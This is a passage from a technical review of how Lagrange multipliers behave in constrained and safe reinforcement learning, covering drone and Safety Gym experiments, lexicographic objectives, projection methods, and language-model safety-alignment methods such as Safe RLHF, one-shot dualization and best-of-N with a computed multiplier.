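and use a multiplier network for λ(s). In infeasible states λ(s) would go to infinity, so they cap it at a large value, λ_max. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, explain that reward stops mattering in infeasible states because the multiplier diverges. This is exactly what the cap prevents. With λ_max = 100, a route that takes the drone 0.1 further outside its permitted altitudes still wins if it earns more than 10 units of extra reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the trained policy matches the intended one only in the limit, as λ_max goes to infinity.

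The proof also assumes that the policy's action can be chosen separately in each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so large penalties in infeasible states can affect its behaviour in feasible ones. The convergence proof's "strict feasibility" assumption only requires some policy with V_h at or below zero in every feasible state. At the edge of the feasible region, the best possible V_h is exactly zero, which leaves no slack. The multiplier may have no finite bound there, and the cap can affect these states as well.

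In the main experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circle whose top and bottom lay outside its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5. With Reachability Constrained RL, the drone learned to follow the permitted part of the circle accurately without leaving those altitudes. A method with a single multiplier earned more reward but broke the limit, as did one with a fixed penalty. A method based on a hand-designed safety function never broke the limit, but the drone only flew back and forth horizontally. On three Safety Gym tasks, Reachability Constrained RL had the fewest violations, with comparable or better rewards. It had more violations early in training because it explores right up to the edge of the feasible region.

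These tests don't measure how the cap affects infeasible states, because they started the drone from four positions where hovering is safe. In training, the drone started at altitudes from 0.25 to 1.75, so about a third of its starting positions already violated the constraint.

A later method that Ganai and colleagues describe, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization, doesn't need an infinite multiplier to make reward irrelevant. It estimates the probability φ(s) that a state is infeasible and minimises

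(1 − φ)(λ × cost − reward) + φ × cost.

The reward term disappears where φ is 1, whatever the value of λ. Where φ is below 1, λ still only rises, because the method's limit is zero and costs can't be negative.

### When oscillation spreads between states

A multiplier network oscillates as a single multiplier does, but its oscillation can spread across states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two causes. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in similar states that are safe. When the policy changes, it visits different states, so the network may lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

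A small example shows how the first problem arises. Suppose that states A and B share one weight and also have one weight each:

λ(A) = w₀ + w₁ and λ(B) = w₀ + w₂.

State A has a violation of 1 and state B has none. With a step size of 0.1, the basic update should raise λ(A) by 0.1 and leave λ(B) unchanged. But gradient ascent on the weights raises both w₀ and w₁ by 0.1. As a result, λ(A) rises by 0.2 instead of 0.1, and λ(B) rises by 0.1 even though state B has no violation.

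Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the value that each multiplier should have after the update and train the network to output those values. For state s, the target is

max(0, λ(s) + ρ × violation at s),

where ρ is the step size. In the example, the network can fit both targets exactly by raising only w₁. A second change is to add the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, with ρ as its weight, so that the policy responds to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. Whenever the overall violation is more than 1/ρ, ρ grows by 1%, up to a cap of 5.

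They compared the method with others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each. All the methods with multipliers used SAC, so the comparison is cleaner than the one for Feasible Actor-Critic. On average across the tasks, the new method earned the highest reward while keeping costs low. Feasible Actor-Critic and the method with a single multiplier oscillated heavily. PID and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method were steadier but often earned less reward. When the researchers kept the squared penalty but went back to gradient ascent on the network's weights, oscillation increased and both reward and safety got worse, so the squared penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement.

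In maps of the multipliers from a navigation task, the new method's multipliers around an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, as its braking distance grew. Inside the obstacle, they fell as speed increased, because a faster robot leaves it sooner. Feasible Actor-Critic's multipliers were almost uniformly high at high speeds, even in places that should have been safe.

The cap of 5 applies to ρ, not to the multipliers. In a state where every policy exceeds the limit by at least v, the target still rises by at least ρv at every update and grows without bound. The convergence proof doesn't cover such states, because it assumes that optimal multipliers exist. It also assumes that the reward is concave and the predicted costs are convex in the policy, which Zhang and colleagues don't show for their tasks.

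Windup can also still occur. The experiments relaxed the limit from zero to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution, so a violation can be large and positive but never lower than −0.1. Suppose ρ is 5 and the predicted cost from some state is 2. If the network fits its target exactly, one update raises the multiplier by 5 × 1.9 = 9.5. Once the predicted cost falls to zero, each update lowers the multiplier by at most 0.5, so undoing that one increase takes at least 19 updates.

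## Multipliers used to enforce a strict order of objectives

To set a useful limit, a designer has to know roughly how much safety is attainable. A limit that is too strict makes the multiplier keep growing, while one that is too loose leaves the system less safe than it could have been. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to set a limit by ranking the objectives in strict order of priority. They aim to find the policies that do best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and so on. In the earlier table of four policies, this selects A, the only one with no cost.

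A strict order also settles conflicts between safety requirements. A self-driving car, for example, should avoid collisions first, obey traffic rules second and keep its passengers comfortable third. If ordinary primal-dual training can't meet two limits at once, both multipliers grow. Their ratio depends on how far each limit is exceeded and on the learning rates, not on which requirement matters more.

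### How the algorithm works

Training maximises every objective here, so safety enters as minus the expected cost. Let K₁ be the current policy's value on the most important objective, K₂ its value on the next, and so on. To improve objective i without harming the ones above it, the algorithm tries to solve

maximise K_i subject to K_j ≥ k_j − τ for every j < i,

where k_j is the best value that training has reached on objective j, and τ is a small tolerance. Each constraint has its own multiplier λ_j.

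Training could finish one objective before starting the next, but Skalse and colleagues expected this to be slow and to need a lot of data. They train on all the objectives at once, and each round has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the critics update their predictions for every objective.
2. For each objective, the program checks whether its estimated value has stopped changing. If not, k_j becomes the current estimate. If so, k_j stays where it is and the multipliers switch to a slower learning rate.
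3. Each multiplier changes to max(0, λ_j + η(k_j − τ − K_j)), so it rises when objective j has dropped more than τ below k_j.
4. The policy takes one step to increase a weighted sum of all the objectives.

With two objectives, the weights in step 4 are β₁ + λ₁β₂ on the first and β₂ on the second, where β₁ and β₂ are the policy's learning rates for the two objectives. The critics update fastest, followed by the policy's updates for the first objective, the first multiplier, and the policy's updates for the second objective. The ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one must tend to zero, as in the two-timescale methods described earlier.

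### The convergence theorem

The theorem takes an ordinary algorithm for one objective and extends its guarantee to any number of ordered objectives. If the ordinary algorithm reaches a local or global optimum to within some error, the lexicographic version reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum to within some error. It assumes that:

- rewards are bounded and the policy is a smooth function of its parameters (twice continuously differentiable);
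- every objective uses the same kind of training signal, such as PPO's;
- the critics converge whenever the policy is held fixed;
- the learning rates meet the conditions above, and τ shrinks to zero faster than the slowest of the policy's learning rates.

Skalse and colleagues apply this to two algorithms. With A2C, a simple relative of PPO, training converges to a local optimum if the critics are linear and there are finitely many states and actions. With PPO and two-layer networks, it converges to a global optimum, with an error that shrinks to zero as the networks get wider.

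If training converges to a mediocre local optimum for the first objective, the constraint preserves that value while the policy improves on the second.

### Why the best attainable value leaves no slack

Suppose a policy is a single number x, with safety K₁ = −x² and reward K₂ = x. The safest policy is x = 0. With no tolerance, the constraint is −x² ≥ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies it, and only with equality, so the problem isn't strictly feasible.

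No finite multiplier can hold the policy at x = 0. The slope of the Lagrangian is 1 − 2λx, which equals 1 at that point whatever the value of λ, so training moves x upwards from 0. The same is true of any smooth safety objective whose maximum lies in the interior of the parameter space. Its slope is zero at the maximum, so no multiple of it can cancel the slope of the reward. A finite multiplier can work if the reward's slope is also zero there, or if the maximum lies at a kink or a boundary, as it can for policies stored as tables.

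A tolerance of 0.01 changes the constraint to x² ≤ 0.01, which gives the safest policy a slack of 0.01. The best permitted policy is then x = 0.1. This is the case C = 0.01 on the earlier √C curve, so the optimal multiplier is again 5.

The policy loses 0.01 of safety and gains 0.1 of reward. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the optimal multiplier to 50 but leaves x at 0.1, so the loss of safety is still 0.01. With a fixed tolerance, safety therefore has strict priority only until it is within 0.01 of its best attainable value. Whether that loss is small depends on the units. An extra 0.01 unsafe steps per episode hardly matters, but an extra 0.01 collisions per trip is one more collision in every hundred trips.

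The tolerance also has to cover errors in estimating k₁. Suppose the safest possible car collides on 2% of its trips, and the program estimates k₁ from 100 trips. There is a 13% chance that none of them includes a collision, in which case the program would record a perfect score. A tolerance of 0.01 would then require a collision rate of at most 1%, which no policy can achieve, so the multiplier would grow for as long as training continued.

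Without any tolerance, lower-priority objectives matter only when policies tie exactly on the higher-priority ones. Ties are common in a small grid world where many routes avoid every hazard, but rare when safety is a continuous quantity that almost every change in behaviour affects slightly.

### What the learning speeds contribute

The theorem requires the tolerance to shrink to zero, which removes the slack again in the limit. In the one-number example, the multiplier would seem to need to grow forever. But the two learning rates also put weight on safety. Dividing the weights from step 4 by β₂ shows that safety has a total weight of

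β₁/β₂ + λ₁

relative to reward, and the first term grows without bound because β₂ shrinks faster than β₁.

Suppose that at update t the learning rates are 1/t^0.7 for the first objective, 1/t^0.8 for the multiplier and 1/t^0.9 for the second objective. The ratio of the two objectives' learning rates, β₁/β₂, is then t^0.2, which is 6.3 after 10,000 updates. Even with a multiplier of zero, this ratio keeps x at about 0.08, where the safety loss is 0.006, within the tolerance of 0.01. If the tolerance shrinks to zero and the policy keeps up with the changing weights, the multiplier grows by no more than about 1.4 during training. The order becomes strict in the limit mainly because reward learning slows down.

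The proof analyses one objective at a time and treats the faster updates as already finished, so it doesn't show this effect. With constant learning rates, the ratio stays fixed and the multiplier has to supply the rest of the weight. Learning rates that shrink over time make reward learning very slow. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method's step-size conditions for complicating the algorithm and slowing convergence.

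The multiplier also appears in the theorem's error term. Let ε be the largest total difference in action probabilities between a desired policy and the closest one the network can represent. The error bound uses the multipliers of a stricter problem, in which every constraint is tighter by

ε × (largest reward per step)/(1 − discount factor).

With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this amounts to 0.01, which uses up a tolerance of 0.01 completely. With any smaller tolerance, no policy can meet the stricter constraint, so its multiplier is infinite and the bound is meaningless. The theorem is therefore useful as the tolerance approaches zero only if ε is zero. Skalse and colleagues point out that ε is zero for policies stored as tables and can be zero for very large networks.

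### Tests on three safety tasks

Skalse and colleagues tested lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO, along with LDQN, a value-based method that has no multiplier. In each state, LDQN keeps the actions whose predicted safety is within a tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The tolerance was 0.1% of the best predicted value in one task and 5% in the other two.

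They compared these with three existing methods, running each method ten times per task. The first was the learned penalty of Tessler and colleagues. The second, AproPO, steers average reward and cost into chosen ranges, and the third keeps the chance of exceeding a cost limit below 5%. All three needed a cost limit, which was 10, 5 and 1 in the three tasks. The lexicographic methods instead minimised cost first.

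In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe area. All the methods except the one that controls the chance of exceeding the limit learned fairly safe policies. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, while lexicographic A2C and PPO had lower costs but earned the least. Some policies in this task earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe area, so the low reward came from training's failure to find the most rewarding of the safest policies, not from putting safety first.

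In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid with unsafe squares, and 10% of the time it moves in a random direction. LDQN was the safest method but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. Lexicographic A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as the learned penalty. But the strict order they were meant to enforce puts safety first, so they rank below LDQN. When random moves make any journey risky, staying near the start may be what that order requires.

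In Intersection, a car drives through dense traffic, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. Every method collided about as often as a car driven at random. Among the constrained methods, Lexicographic A2C and the learned penalty reached the destination most often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because training moves on to the second objective when the first is too hard. That is a doubtful advantage when the first objective is safety, because the car gets better at reaching its destination without colliding any less.

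They also found that training time on randomly generated environments with 256 or 512 states grew less than proportionally with the number of objectives, so using many ranked objectives may be practical. In a further test on CartSafe, training on the objectives one after the other gave similar costs to training on them together.

### A fixed limit under a lexicographic name

LexiSafe trains a policy from stored data, without letting it act during training. It describes its ordering as a strict hierarchy, but the reward phase only requires the cost to stay below a fixed limit, κ, so safety has priority only up to that limit. Each update changes the policy first to reduce cost and then to increase reward, with a penalty whose multiplier follows the basic update. Constant learning rates are enough, and the limit can leave slack, so nothing in the method inherently makes the multiplier grow.

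The multiplier has a different problem. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's cost from a random batch of the stored data, but without a correction, this estimates the cost of whichever policy collected the data. If that cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the measured violation stays near 5 and the multiplier keeps rising, even if the new policy's cost falls to 10. Their version for several costs mixes in a critic's predictions, which should reduce this problem.

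### Removing the harmful part of each update

Tercan and Prabhu enforce an order of objectives without storing any multiplier. Each objective except the last has a threshold, and training optimizes the most important objective that is still below its threshold. Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm removes from each update the part that would harm a more important objective.

Suppose a policy has two parameters. The direction that most improves safety is (1, 0), and the direction that most improves reward is (−2, 3). The −2 would reduce safety, so the projection removes it and leaves (0, 3). Adding twice the safety direction to the reward direction gives the same result:

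(−2, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 3).

The projection is therefore equivalent to calculating a new multiplier for every update, which is 2 in this example. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the multiplier becomes 20 at once and the direction stays the same. Since nothing accumulates between updates, the penalty can't wind up during a long breach or lag behind the policy.

The projected direction is at right angles to the safety direction, so following it is only guaranteed to preserve safety if steps are infinitely small. For example, take a safety objective of −(x² + y²) and a policy at (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) is at right angles to the safety direction, but a step of 0.1 along it lowers safety from −1 to −1.01. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the update towards the safety direction by a chosen angle Δ. In this example, a tilt of 2 degrees keeps safety from falling for steps of up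 to 0.07. They prove that, if the objectives are concave and smooth and the steps are small enough, no objective that has met its threshold gets worse. The current objective improves until no sufficiently safe direction is left. With neural network policies, the objectives generally aren't concave.

Tilting can make training too cautious. In a test with two simple functions and a threshold of −0.5 for the first, the first function ended at −0.450, higher than necessary, and the second at −0.580. When the algorithm ignored the first function whenever it was comfortably above its threshold, they ended at −0.496 and −0.554, but the path zigzagged because training repeatedly let the first function fall too far and then had to correct it.

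Projection also has trouble at the exact maximum of a higher objective. In the earlier example with K₁ = −x², the slope of safety is zero at x = 0, so projection removes nothing from the reward update. A step of 0.1 towards more reward takes the policy to x = 0.1, where the slopes of safety and reward point in opposite directions. Plain projection then removes the whole update, and the policy stays there. The loss of safety is 0.01, the same as with a tolerance of 0.01, but here the step size determines the loss.

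### How well projection works in practice

Tercan and Prabhu tested their method on small mazes with ten random seeds each. When the first objective was to avoid penalty tiles and the second was to save time, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid the tiles, 4 of 10 did. These success rates are modest for such small problems, though they improve on an older value-based method that can't solve either task reliably. In a third task with six ordered objectives, the result depended heavily on Δ, and projection without tilt failed.

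They used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm with noisy updates, and suggest that a steadier algorithm would make the method less sensitive. Noise especially affects projection because each update relies on a single estimate of each objective's direction. A multiplier adds up violations over many updates, which averages out some of the noise.

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their own projection method with lexicographic PPO, which uses multipliers, and a 2024 projection method, using ten seeds. A simulated agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Lexicographic PPO earned more for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, as did the 2024 method. When the task had two ranked goals, lexicographic PPO still failed to avoid the obstacle, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to the multiplier's settings.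 The 2024 method got stuck on the first goal because suitable thresholds were hard to choose. The new method completed every objective in the one-goal task and followed the intended order when the two goals' priorities were swapped.

This success depends on both projection and a random cut-off in the list of priorities. The new method picks a cut-off for each update and ignores the objectives below it. With three objectives, about a third of the updates therefore train only the most important one. Without the cut-off, the agent hit the obstacle in the one-goal task and favoured the less important goal in the two-goal task. Early in training, it had seen too few situations to estimate which updates would harm the higher objectives, so the projection let harmful ones through.

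## Language-model methods that solve for, predict or bound the multiplier

Safe RLHF updates the multiplier λ alongside a policy with billions of parameters, so a multiplier that oscillates or overshoots wastes a lot of compute. But the penalty for drifting from the reference model gives the best policy for each λ a simple formula, which makes it possible to find the right multiplier before training starts.

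### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, and let S(y) = R(y) − λC(y) be the answer's score. For a fixed λ, training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of S under π) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y sampled from the policy π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π₀ are identical.

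Now consider the policy

π_λ(y) = π₀(y)e^(S(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)e^(S(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives S(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π_λ).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_λ. So π_λ is the best policy, as in the formula from Wachi and colleagues, and its value is β ln Z. No other policy does as well. In the earlier examples without a drift penalty, several policies could tie at the optimal multiplier, so training with λ fixed at that value could settle on a policy that broke the limit. The drift penalty rules out ties, so in theory one training run at the right λ is enough.

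Averaging β ln Z over prompts and adding λd gives the best value of the Lagrangian as a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = (average of β ln Z over prompts) + λd.

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) minimise this function before training the model. As before, D is convex and its slope is minus the violation of the best policy, so at its minimum either the expected cost equals the limit or λ is zero. With a drift penalty, its curvature is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

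Z is also the average of e^(S/β) over answers from the reference model, so a program can estimate D at any λ from one stored batch of scored answers, without training anything.

### An example with two answers

Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers, each half the time. The harmful answer has a reward and cost of 1, and the safe answer has a reward and cost of 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of the harmful answer under π_λ are e^(10(1 − λ)). The average cost is the share of harmful answers, so a limit of 0.05 allows at most 5% of answers to be harmful.

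| λ | Harmful answers | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 0.931 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 1.29 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.031 |

D is lowest at λ = 1.29, where the policy exactly meets the limit. The minimum of 0.0005 is also the best value of the constrained problem, because 5% harmful answers give a reward of 0.05 and the drift penalty subtracts 0.0495.

For any limit d below one half, the required multiplier is

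λ = 1 + 0.1 ln((1 − d)/d).

A limit of 0.1% requires a λ of 1.69, and each further tenfold cut in the limit adds about 0.23. λ grows much more slowly here than with the earlier reward curve √C, where a hundredfold cut in the limit raised the multiplier tenfold. But zero harm still requires an infinite λ, because the reference model sometimes gives the harmful answer and no finite penalty reduces that answer's probability to exactly zero.

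The basic update would reach these values very slowly. With a limit of zero and a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 10,000 updates to go from λ = 1 to 1.69, and about 100,000 to reach 1.92, even if the policy is always the best one for the current λ. As the harm rate falls, the violation shrinks and each update raises λ by less, so each tenfold cut in the harm rate takes ten times as many updates as the last.

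Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the multiplier for a 5% limit from 1.29 to 10.29, and the policy trained with the new value still gives 5% harmful answers. The calculation therefore gives safety priority up to the limit at any scale of reward. The training run that follows, however, trades reward against safety at a fixed λ. If the developer changed the rewards but kept λ at 1.29, the model would almost always give the harmful answer, and nothing during training would correct it.

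### One-shot dualization in practice

In Huang and colleagues' method, the limit is the margin by which the trained model must be safer, on average, than the reference model. Like the earlier comparison of whole cost distributions, this needs no meaningful zero on the cost scale, and here the zero can even differ between prompts.

The experiments used the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and scored its answers with the reward (R) and cost (C) models from the first Safe RLHF round. To find λ, they used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. One answer in each pair was then labelled as preferred, with a probability that depended on the difference in R − λC between the two. The model was trained on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning.

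The researchers chose eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4, calculated λ for each, and trained a model with each value. The calculation predicted the measured safety gains well, and the models came close to meeting their margins. As λ rose, safety generally improved and helpfulness declined.

When GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's answers with those of the starting model, the new method was the safest of those tested at any given level of helpfulness. The others included Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF. However, Beaver-v1 is a single model trained for one limit, while the new method traced a curve using several values of λ. The comparison supports solving for λ as an alternative that needs less compute, but it doesn't show how much instability in the multiplier had hurt Beaver-v1's performance.

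The number of stored answers per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. The calculated λ settled with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for large margins. The two-answer example suggests why. If a program stores only four answers per prompt, all four are harmful for one prompt in 16. No λ can shift those prompts towards a safe answer that isn't in the data, so the estimated harm rate never falls below 6.25%. A limit of 5% then looks impossible to meet, and the calculated λ grows without bound, although the true value is 1.29.

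A second version needs no reward or cost model. The researchers use DPO to train one copy of the model to be helpful and another to be safe. Rearranging the formula for the best policy then gives each answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained copy's probability to the reference model's, plus a constant for each prompt. This version did slightly worse, mainly because the two copies were imperfect and their probabilities didn't reflect people's preferences accurately.

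Li and colleagues object that a neural network may not be able to reach the policy in the formula. In the two-answer example, if training moves the log-odds of the harmful answer only half as far as it should, the harm rate at λ = 1.29 is 19% instead of 5%. Primal-dual training would respond by raising λ, but a λ calculated in advance stays fixed. The close match between predicted and measured safety suggests that the problem was small in these experiments. A developer can also measure the trained model's cost and, if it is too high, train again with a higher λ.

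Errors in the scoring models are harder to detect. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting losses of reward and safety are at most proportional to the size of the errors. But their experiments treated the cost model as the ground truth, so the agreement between predicted and measured safety gives no information about harm that the cost model misses.

### Applying the multiplier without training

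*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function D but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its method, LARA, calculates λ by binary search, using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. The search works because a higher λ never raises the expected cost of π_λ. For each user prompt, the model writes several answers and the program returns the one with the highest R − λC (best-of-N sampling).

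The table shows how λ depends on the cost limit for Llama-3.2-3B with 20 candidate answers.

| Cost limit | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The jump from 1.66 to 17.37 occurs because the limit is close to the lowest cost the method can reach. Even with an infinite λ, the method can only pick the safest of the 20 candidates for each prompt. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ within a fixed range, partly because the optimal value may not be finite. The top of that range acts as a cap and has the drawbacks described earlier.

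They describe λ as exact for methods that choose among whole answers, but it is only approximate for best-of-N sampling. The calculation assumes the policy π_λ, which samples answers with probabilities that depend on their scores, whereas best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring answer. In the two-answer example with four candidates, best-of-N gives a harmful answer 94% of the time when λ is just below 1 and 6.25% of the time when it is just above. At the calculated λ of 1.29, the harmful-answer rate therefore exceeds the 5% limit with four candidates, but falls to about one in a million with 20. Real scores vary more smoothly, and the average cost in the table was always slightly below the limit.

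The paper also proves that the estimate of λ approaches the true value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. The error bound is far too loose to be useful in practice, because it contains a term proportional to e^(4(R_max + λ_max C_max)/β), where R_max, λ_max and C_max are the largest reward, multiplier and cost. If R_max = 1, λ_max = 2, C_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this term is e^120, and the bound would be informative only with more than 10^100 answers per prompt.

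On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calculated λ of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights unchanged. With λ = 0 its answers were very harmful, and with λ = 2 they were less helpful but only slightly safer. Safe RLHF did better than all of these. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the rater, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the benefit of the calculated λ still appears only in scores from learned models.

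They also tried methods that use the score to choose each token as the model writes. The formula for π_λ covers whole answers, and finding the exact probability of the next token would require averaging over every possible continuation, so λ is only a rule of thumb here. The separate scoring models rated these methods' answers as safer but less helpful than the original model's.

### Predicting the next step

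Li and colleagues keep the training loop and change how it takes its steps. An ordinary update responds to the other variable's current value, which is about to change. Their optimistic method estimates the next value first and responds to that. It stores an actual policy and multiplier as well as a predicted pair, and each round has four steps:

1. From the actual policy, take a trial step using the previous predicted multiplier. This gives the new predicted policy.
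2. From the actual multiplier, take a trial step using the violation of the previous predicted policy. This gives the new predicted multiplier.
3. Return to the actual policy and take the real step, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Return to the actual multiplier and take the real step, using the violation of the new predicted policy.

For the predicted pair, this amounts to replacing each step with twice the current step minus the previous one. In the rotating two-variable system, 100 ordinary simultaneous steps of size 0.1 increased the swing from 0.5 to 0.82. With 100 optimistic steps of the same size, it shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.30.

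For a language model, the researchers use a simpler version. The policy follows ordinary PPO, and only the multiplier's update changes, with the current violation Δ replaced by

2 × (current Δ) − (previous Δ).

In the earlier run with violations of 20, 10 and −10, the basic update gave multipliers of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40. The optimistic update gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, assuming the violation just before these was also 20. λ therefore stops rising while the cost is falling and drops sharply once the policy meets the limit.

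This correction is a form of PI control with equal proportional and integral gains, since each update adds the violation plus its latest change. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 100 times their integral gain on the button task, so the damping here is comparatively weak. Li and colleagues apply the correction to ln λ, as in Safe RLHF, so its effect on λ also depends on λ's current size.

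### What the last-iterate theorem covers

The main theorem is that the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimal pair. The error is KL(π*, π), where π* is the optimal policy, plus the squared distance between the current and optimal multipliers. After t updates, it is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1), with ρ below 1. If ρ were 0.99, this bound would halve about every 69 updates.

The theorem requires a strictly feasible limit, bounded rewards and costs, suitable step sizes, and a reference model that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability, p_min. Language models normally meet the last condition in principle, but p_min is tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens, so p_min can't be larger than 10^−450.

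Most importantly, the theorem assumes that training can assign any probabilities to the answers. For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the best solution the network can represent. The size of this neighbourhood depends on p_min and on the error in each policy update. It also includes a factor of about 2/(1 − ρ), which is 2,000 when ρ = 0.999, so small errors can add up when convergence is slow.

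An example with two possible actions illustrates the difference. One action earns a reward of 1 but may be chosen at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference model already chooses it, and β is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged.

Whether the ordinary method converges in this example depends on the step size, because the drift penalty supplies some friction. If the policy takes natural gradient steps, as in the theory, the friction near the solution is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 per update. Taking finite simultaneous steps pushes the iterates outwards by 0.6² × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.076, which exceeds the friction, so the ordinary method spirals outwards. With both step sizes below about 0.24, the friction is larger than the push and the ordinary method converges too. Optimistic updates allow larger steps, but they aren't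 necessary for convergence here.

The language-model experiment is similar. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the first-round Safe RLHF scoring models, and chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version became less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher on both reward and safety. This is good evidence that the correction makes training less sensitive to a badly chosen step size. A comparison at well-tuned step sizes would show whether it also improves the final model. We can't infer that from the theorem, because the experiment used PPO and a logarithmic multiplier.

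### Bounded multipliers for over-optimised rewards

Other methods update the multiplier in response to violations as usual but restrict the weights it can produce. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, did this to stop training from raising a reward model's score past what they call a proxy point, beyond which a higher score goes with worse answers. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic measures of quality as rewards. The policy had to reach the proxy point of each reward and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original model.

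In the version that required each reward to stay exactly at its proxy point, the multipliers could be positive or negative, so training could push an excessive reward back down. A tanh function kept them between −1 and 1. This version gave the best results at the end of training and remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. However, the results were measured by an average of other automatic measures, and finding the proxy points took several extra training runs.

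The tanh function made the multipliers slow to change near a bound. If the underlying number falls from 3 to 2, its tanh falls only from 0.995 to 0.964. Moskovitz and colleagues used very little momentum because they found that it made this worse, as Sohrabi and colleagues' later analysis would predict. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method, the multipliers still stayed high for too long after the policy had met its targets, so the paper replaced tanh with clipping at −1 and 1. A clipped multiplier starts to fall as soon as the violation changes sign, because nothing accumulates beyond the bound.

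### Weights that add up to one

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that add up to 1, a method Roy and colleagues developed for video game characters. Each constraint has its own adjustable number z, reward has a corresponding number z_R, and each weight is proportional to e raised to its number. A constraint's weight relative to the weight on reward still has no upper limit, because the weight on reward can shrink towards zero.

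They combine these weights with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way of training language models without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO normalises each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive normalised score become more likely.

With several signals, a developer can mix reward and cost before or after normalising them. Mixing first seems natural, but it changes what the weights mean. The effective weight on each normalised signal becomes

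(chosen weight) × (standard deviation of the signal)/(standard deviation of the mixture).

Suppose that rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.4, costs have a standard deviation of 0.075, and the two are uncorrelated. With weights of 0.2 on reward and 0.8 on cost, the weighted reward has a standard deviation of 0.08, the weighted cost 0.06, and their sum 0.10. Dividing the first two by the third gives effective weights of 0.8 on reward and 0.6 on cost, although cost was supposed to count four times as much as reward.

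| Chosen weights (reward, cost) | Effective weights if mixed first |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.51, 0.86 |
| 0.2, 0.8, with rewards multiplied by ten | 0.997, 0.075 |

The effective weights also change from group to group as the standard deviations change, even when the chosen weights stay fixed during training. With several constraints, raising the weight on one can change the balance among all the others.

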